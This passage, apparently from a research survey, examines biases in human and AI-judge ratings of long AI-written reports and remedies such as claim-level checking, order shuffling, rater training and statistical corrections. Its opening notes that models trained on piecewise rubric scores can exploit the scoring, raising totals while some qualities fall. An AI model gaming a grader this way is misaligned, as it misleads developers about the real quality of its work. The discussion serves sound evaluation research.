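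One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted criteria, five of them about an emergency. An answer that meets every criterion except telling the user to call an ambulance scores 90% if each criterion counts separately, but 50% if the five emergency criteria count only as a group. Grouping the existing criteria this way recovered about a third of the loss, and having the AI judge give one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. Both remedies still left the model well below its starting level.

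Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar problem with rubrics that score several qualities. As a model's total score rose during training, its scores on some of those qualities fell. Developers who use piecewise scores as a reward should therefore track the separate scores as well as the total. AI judges did the grading in all three studies, but a model could exploit the same rules with human graders.

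### A protocol for a 3,000-word report

The following design is an untested proposal for rating a report meant to support a decision, such as choosing a supplier. Its weights would need to change for other purposes.

Two readers first list the report's checkable claims and mark as key the ones the conclusion depends on. They do this before anyone checks the facts, so that finding an error can't affect how important a claim seems. Suppose they list 100 claims, 10 key and 90 supporting.

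| Part | What raters judge | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Key claims | All 10, each right or wrong | 30 |
| Supporting claims | A random 10 from each third of the report, each right or wrong | 30 |
| The whole report | Whether it answers the question, covers what matters, agrees with itself and reads clearly | 40 |
| Limit | A false key claim | Total can't exceed 50 |

Each key claim is worth 3 points and each supporting claim a third of a point, so a key claim counts nine times as much. If most key claims are in the conclusion, the ending will have extra weight, but only because the designers decided that those claims matter.

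Sampling from each third ensures that the checkers cover the middle. Because the thirds may contain different numbers of claims, the score has to correct for this. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines numbers in papers written by AI agents, weights each checked claim by the inverse of its chance of selection. With *yⱼ* equal to 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, and πⱼ for the chance of selecting it, the estimated share of correct claims is

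$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_j y_j/\pi_j}{\sum_j 1/\pi_j}$$

Suppose a report's thirds contain 20, 30 and 40 supporting claims, and checkers examine 10 from each. Each checked claim then stands for 2, 3 or 4 claims, depending on its third. If the checkers find one error in the first third, two in the middle and three in the last, the estimated share of claims without errors is (9 × 2 + 8 × 3 + 7 × 4)/90, or 78%, compared with 80% without the weighting. Checking only 30 of the 90 claims gives the report's total a margin of error of about 4 points.

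Checkers see the claims in random order, each with its surrounding paragraph for context. This should stop first impressions and contrasts between neighbouring claims from consistently favouring one part of the report. The organisers can also plant a few errors at random places, as Huang and colleagues did with their test claims. If checkers catch fewer of these errors in one part of the report, their judgments still depend on position.

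A different person reads the report from start to finish, without seeing the checkers' verdicts, and scores the four qualities in the table from 1 to 5. This reader may still overweight the ending, but their score makes up only 40% of the total. If a late error lowers the reader's score by 10 points more than an early one on a 100-point scale, it lowers the final score by 4 points more.

The limit prevents polish from making up for a serious error. Suppose Report C has no false key claims, the same supporting claims as the example above, and whole-report scores totaling 20 of 40 points. Its total is 30 + 23 + 20 = 73. Report D has one false key claim, no other errors, and whole-report scores totaling 30 points. Its total would be 27 + 30 + 30 = 87, but the limit reduces it to 50, so C ranks higher. Because a single mistaken verdict could trigger the limit, a second checker should confirm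 the error with evidence. Publishing the separate scores would let readers with other priorities apply their own weights.

How long checking takes depends mostly on what checkers need to consult. Krishna and colleagues' raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause with the source document in front of them. At that rate, 40 claims would take less than half an hour. Checking claims against the scientific literature takes far longer. *DeepFact* needed over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, including the later rounds, and at that rate 40 claims would take about 17 hours.

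Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, so checking a report with 40 claims would cost about $300. At that price, checking both reports in each of Lv and colleagues' 5,651 pairs would cost about $3.4 million. Comparing two finished models would cost less. Shaib and colleagues found that about 50 articles were enough to tell which of two summarisation models people preferred, and checking 50 pairs of reports would cost about $30,000. Comparing models of similar quality would require more pairs.

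## Randomising, training raters and correcting the labels

Checking reports claim by claim costs too much for most training data, so developers will keep collecting overall ratings. To reduce bias in these ratings, they can shuffle what raters see, train the raters, redesign the page or adjust the labels afterwards. Most of these remedies target biases in the rating process, such as a preference for whichever output comes second, and few change how much weight a rater gives to a passage inside an output.

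### What shuffling cancels

Suppose two reports are equally good, but raters favour the one they read second by 0.13 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the size estimated earlier from the HelpSteer2-Preference data. Each report wins 53% of the time when read second and 47% when read first. If a coin toss decides the order for each rater, each report wins 50% of the time on average. One report might still come second in 55 of 100 comparisons by chance, but that would raise its win rate by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with a sampling error of 5 points.

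If one of the reports has a polished ending that these raters overvalue by 0.2, that report wins 58% of the time when second and 52% when first. Shuffling averages these to 55%, the same win rate the ending would produce if raters didn't favour the second report. The ending moves with the report, so shuffling can't remove its effect.

A strong lean also makes real differences look smaller. If a judge's lean is 2 points, an output that is 1 point better wins 95% of the time in the favoured position and 27% in the other. The average win rate is 61%, which suggests a gap of 0.45 points instead of 1. Human raters' leans seem too small for this to matter, but some AI judges have much larger ones.

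Developers sometimes reverse the order of the options in the training data instead of on the rater's screen. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, added a copy of every comparison with the two options and the label reversed. This prevents a reward model from learning that position matters. But each person still chose in only one order, so if the stronger model's answers had always come second, raters' bias towards one position would remain in the data and look like a difference in quality.

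Shuffling the order of tasks works in a similar way. In one experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, 240 workers rated five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items got lower scores the later they appeared, and the best item got somewhat higher scores. Shuffling gives every item the same mix of early and late positions, so the ranking is fair, but early scores still understate the differences between items. Letting raters practise on a few good and bad reports first should reduce this problem.

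Showing each rater the texts in a different random order can turn a shared order bias into disagreement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, and the paper suggests that this partly explains why their scores differed. Lower agreement after shuffling therefore does not always mean the raters are worse.

### Repeated items, breaks and separate raters

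Repeating some items without telling raters shows how stable their judgments are. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock sentence pattern in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 items twice. The first gave the same label both times for 61 items and the second for 67. The second annotator called 5.6% of recent items annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day, though the rate was flat within each batch. If a developer had one model's reports rated on the first day and another's on the second, a shift like this could look like a difference in quality between the models. Mixing both models' reports on both days would prevent that.

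Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect genuine preferences. They found that one person had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that this adds about 5% to the cost of a large project with short items, but they haven't tested the advice.

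Following the same advice for long reports would take each rater 2.5 to 3.75 hours, assuming 15 repeats at 10 to 15 minutes per pair. Raters may also recognise a report they have already spent ten minutes on. Repeats can't reveal a stable bias, because a rater who always overweights endings can give the same answer both times. Repeating a report with its sections in a different order would test for this bias.

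The studies discussed so far support session limits only indirectly. People labelling conversations showed signs of fatigue after about an hour, but we can't infer from this how many reports a rater can judge well in a day. A limit adds little to pay costs because the total working time stays the same, though the project takes longer. Developers could set the limit by giving raters pairs with a known better output throughout the day and noting when errors increase.

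The evidence for requiring raters to reread is also indirect. Peak-end effects disappeared in an experiment where people could see a whole series at once, and raters who reread AI responses tended to agree more with others. But a second full reading nearly doubles the cost. It would be cheaper to require raters to review their notes on each section before they choose.

Using a separate rater for each quality would stop one person's mood from raising all the scores together, and would remove the effect of question order. *Annotation Sensitivity* describes hate-speech research in which people labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, but 33.8% in one of the other versions. However, a rater who scores only accuracy still reads the report's confident prose, so style could still make up 40% of the accuracy rating, as in the earlier halo example. To remove that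 influence, the accuracy rater would have to see the claims in neutral wording.

### Teaching raters how to combine what they see

Recency effects persisted even after people were taught how much each piece of evidence was worth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead taught people how to combine what they saw. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van gains or loses points as it moves, then chose between pairs of short routes. The researchers tried to steer them towards one of the two preference models described earlier. The "sum" rule favours the route with more points so far, while the "regret" rule also counts what could still be gained.

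The researchers had set the points, so they could count how many choices matched each rule. The table compares people they tried to steer and people they didn't.

| What the researchers changed | Target rule | People steered / not steered | Matches without steering | Matches with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant totals on screen | Sum | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
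| Trained people in the same game | Sum | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Sum | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | Sum | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the totals isn't possible for reports, because nobody has a true score for each passage. Training is more practical. The training included worked examples, practice pairs with feedback and warnings against the rival rule. Trained people also saw a question that named their rule, such as which path had "the highest score so far", so part of the effect could come from that wording.

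Wording alone had a smaller effect. People matched the sum rule more often when asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" than when asked which they preferred. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference. In a version of the game with random events, neither question tested made people match its target rule significantly more often. The groups were also very small. If one person in a group of nine went from matching half the time to matching every time, the group's average would rise by nearly 6 percentage points.

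Raters can follow a rule more closely without judging better. People trained on the sum rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule. Rewards learned from their choices also led to comparatively poor play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the sum rule, which, as noted earlier, doesn't always recover the right reward. Training can also be tiring. In the new game, people who had learned the regret rule found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned the sum rule.

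A version for reports could use practice pairs whose sections experts have already scored, and correct raters whenever their choice contradicts the average. This would be harder to learn than the game, because a report takes minutes to read and its sections don't come with points. Developers could first try changing the question, which takes almost no effort, by asking raters which report is better on average across its sections instead of which one they prefer. In Scharbert and colleagues' study, the extra weight on people's best and last moments nearly disappeared when they were asked for an average.

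### Redesigning the page

Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues preregistered a study of how page design affects people who rate AI texts (*Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*). In the first part, 20 people each used one of four rating methods, five per method. Many overlooked the definitions of the criteria, which appeared only when they hovered over an icon. Those who had to scroll between the text and the questions often complained about it.

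The researchers then redesigned the page for one method, in which raters score each text on ten criteria. They added an introduction and clickable definitions, kept the text visible during scrolling, and put all the questions in one grid with a labelled five-point scale. Five new raters used this version. They took 16 minutes longer on average than raters using the original, mostly because they wrote more about their reasons (177 words each, up from 52). Each version produced 400 ratings, from five raters scoring eight texts on ten criteria, and the share given the middle score fell from about 15% (59 ratings) to 8% (33).

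Fewer middle scores could mean that raters were judging more carefully, but the new scale labels could also have caused the change. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions. Agreement between raters rose from 0.965 to 0.975, but the paper gives a confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.26 for both figures, which must be an error because it contains neither. The study didn't test for peak or ending effects. Keeping the text in view should still reduce both, because raters can look back more easily, but a long report won't fit on one screen.

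### Estimating the position term

Developers can also correct labels after collecting them. *DIAL* estimates how much each judge favours a position by adding a position term to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose report B wins 80% of the time when shown second and 60% when shown first. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these are advantages of 1.39 and 0.41. The judge's bias towards the second position is half their difference, 0.49. B's real advantage is their average, 0.90, which corresponds to a 71% chance of winning.

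The method works even if raters don't see every pair in both orders. Suppose they compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, seeing the first-named output first each time. When the three score differences are added, the differences in quality cancel, leaving three times the raters' lean towards one position. The method fails if one group of outputs always comes first and the other always second, or if each output appears in only one comparison, because a higher score for the second output could then be due to either its quality or its position.

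In tests where only 5% of the comparisons were swapped, *DIAL* predicted human choices reliably, while methods that ignored order did much worse. But it estimates biases only for AI judges, and its equation for human raters has no position term. Adding one would be simple if people had judged some pairs in both orders.

This correction assumes that an unbiased judgment is what the rater would choose if position had no effect, and that the lean is the same for every pair. The contrast effects described earlier could make the lean vary between pairs and still give an estimated lean of zero. The method can't detect an ending effect, because a report keeps its ending in both positions.

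### Lowering the weight of choices that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask an AI judge to estimate the probability *D* that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. They use this estimate to set how strongly the choice affects the reward model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

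When β is close to 0, the choice has almost no effect on the reward model's training. The threshold θ is the value of *D* at which β is one half, and *k* sets how sharply β changes around that threshold. With θ = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias has a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability has a β of 0.05.

Horter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke known reasoning errors. The researchers assigned the preference labels themselves, without human raters, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. On the larger set, of about 29,000 questions, the model answered 42.4% correctly before any training, about 1.7% after training with a fixed β of 1, and 67.6% after training with the adjustment.

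In the example above, the three biased labels have a total adjusted weight of 0.15 and the correct one has 0.95, so the correct answer wins. A fixed β would reduce all four labels equally, and the biased answer would still win three to one. The method therefore depends on the AI judge recognising the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to correct cases where it consistently mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one.

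The method assumes that a biased choice looks wrong when examined alone, which is often true of textbook reasoning errors but not of ending effects. In the earlier example of solid answer A and uneven answer B, peak-end raters choose B 82% of the time, compared with 30% for raters who average. About 30 of every 82 choices of B would therefore have happened without the bias, and nothing in a single choice shows which ones. To do better, the AI judge would need to know how much each passage should count, and it could then rate the answers itself.

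### Filtering inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when developers drop inconsistent raters. They used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximally harmful). For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, Ghafouri's team divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. Raters with low ratios counted as consistent, and they scored prompts about 13 points higher on average than the inconsistent raters.

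The paper reports that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix gives a smaller figure. Keeping only the consistent half of raters changed 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3%. Keeping only the inconsistent half changed 11, and the 18.6% figure seems to add the two. The simulation also drew only five raters at a time, so some close verdicts could have changed by chance.

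The measure can make a rater who notices large differences within a theme look inconsistent, because the prompts deliberately range from harmless to clearly harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering produces better reward models, and that a rater who consistently misunderstands a criterion would pass the filter.

Filtering out inconsistent raters could make an ending effect worse, because the consistent raters may be the more biased ones. If raters judge A and B twice, and their two choices are independent, those who judge by peak and end repeat their choice 70% of the time, compared with 58% for those who average the passages, because the two answers are closer in average quality than in peak and end quality. On pairs like this, a filter based on repeated items would keep a larger share of the biased raters than of the others.

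### Why endings need a different test

Developers might try to correct for endings by adding a term for them to the Bradley-Terry formula. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why this fails. Let *x* measure a fixed feature of an output, such as how strong its ending is, and let *c* be how much judges overvalue the feature. The difference that determines the choice is

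$$(r_A - r_B) + c\,(x_A - x_B)$$

If we add δ*x* to every output's quality *r* and subtract δ from *c*, this difference stays the same for every pair. The choices therefore fit equally well whether strong endings are overvalued or reports with strong endings really are better. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with AI judges, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help distinguish the two explanations.

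Statistical software still gives an answer because it adds the assumption that quality and the feature are unrelated. This correction helped when the assumption was roughly true, but did harm once the correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setting. Good reports probably tend to have good endings, so the correction could easily penalise them for their quality.

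To measure the effect of order, researchers could put a report's best section last for some raters and in the middle for others, and compare both versions with the same rival. If the report wins 60% of the time with the section last and 50% with it in the middle, the difference is 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale. This assumes that reordering doesn't change the report's quality, so it works only for reports with self-contained sections. Developers could then train the reward model to give both versions the same score, although this is untested.

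The other solution is to check a proposed correction against a few trusted labels and use it only if it improves agreement with them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 decisions when there were at least ten trusted labels. For long reports, the trusted labels could come from piecewise rating. At about $300 per report, rating ten this way would cost $3,000, which is affordable even when rating the whole dataset is not.

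### Matching remedies to biases

| Bias | Best-supported remedy | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the first or second output | Random order for each rater, with some pairs swapped to measure the lean | Almost none, plus the repeated comparisons | Strong, because the average lean cancels by design |
| Contrast with earlier outputs and shifting standards | Shuffled tasks and practice on a range of reports | Low | Moderate for shuffling, from experiments with simple items; practice is untested |
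| Fatigue | Session limits, set with the help of check items | Low in pay, but slower | Weak, from signs of fatigue in related tasks |
| Random inconsistency | More raters per item, with hidden repeats to measure the problem | About 5% extra for repeats of short items, much more for long reports | Strong for averaging out independent errors; the benefit of dropping raters is unknown |
| Halo effect | Separate raters who check claims in neutral wording | High | Good evidence of the bias, but only indirect evidence for the remedy |
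| Recognisable reasoning errors | Lower weight for choices that an AI judge flags | One AI judgment per comparison | Moderate, from simulated labels only |
| Peak, ending and opening effects | The same sections in different orders to measure the bias, and a question about average quality to reduce it | High for reordering, almost none for the question | Strong in theory for reordering; weak for the question, from ratings of happiness |
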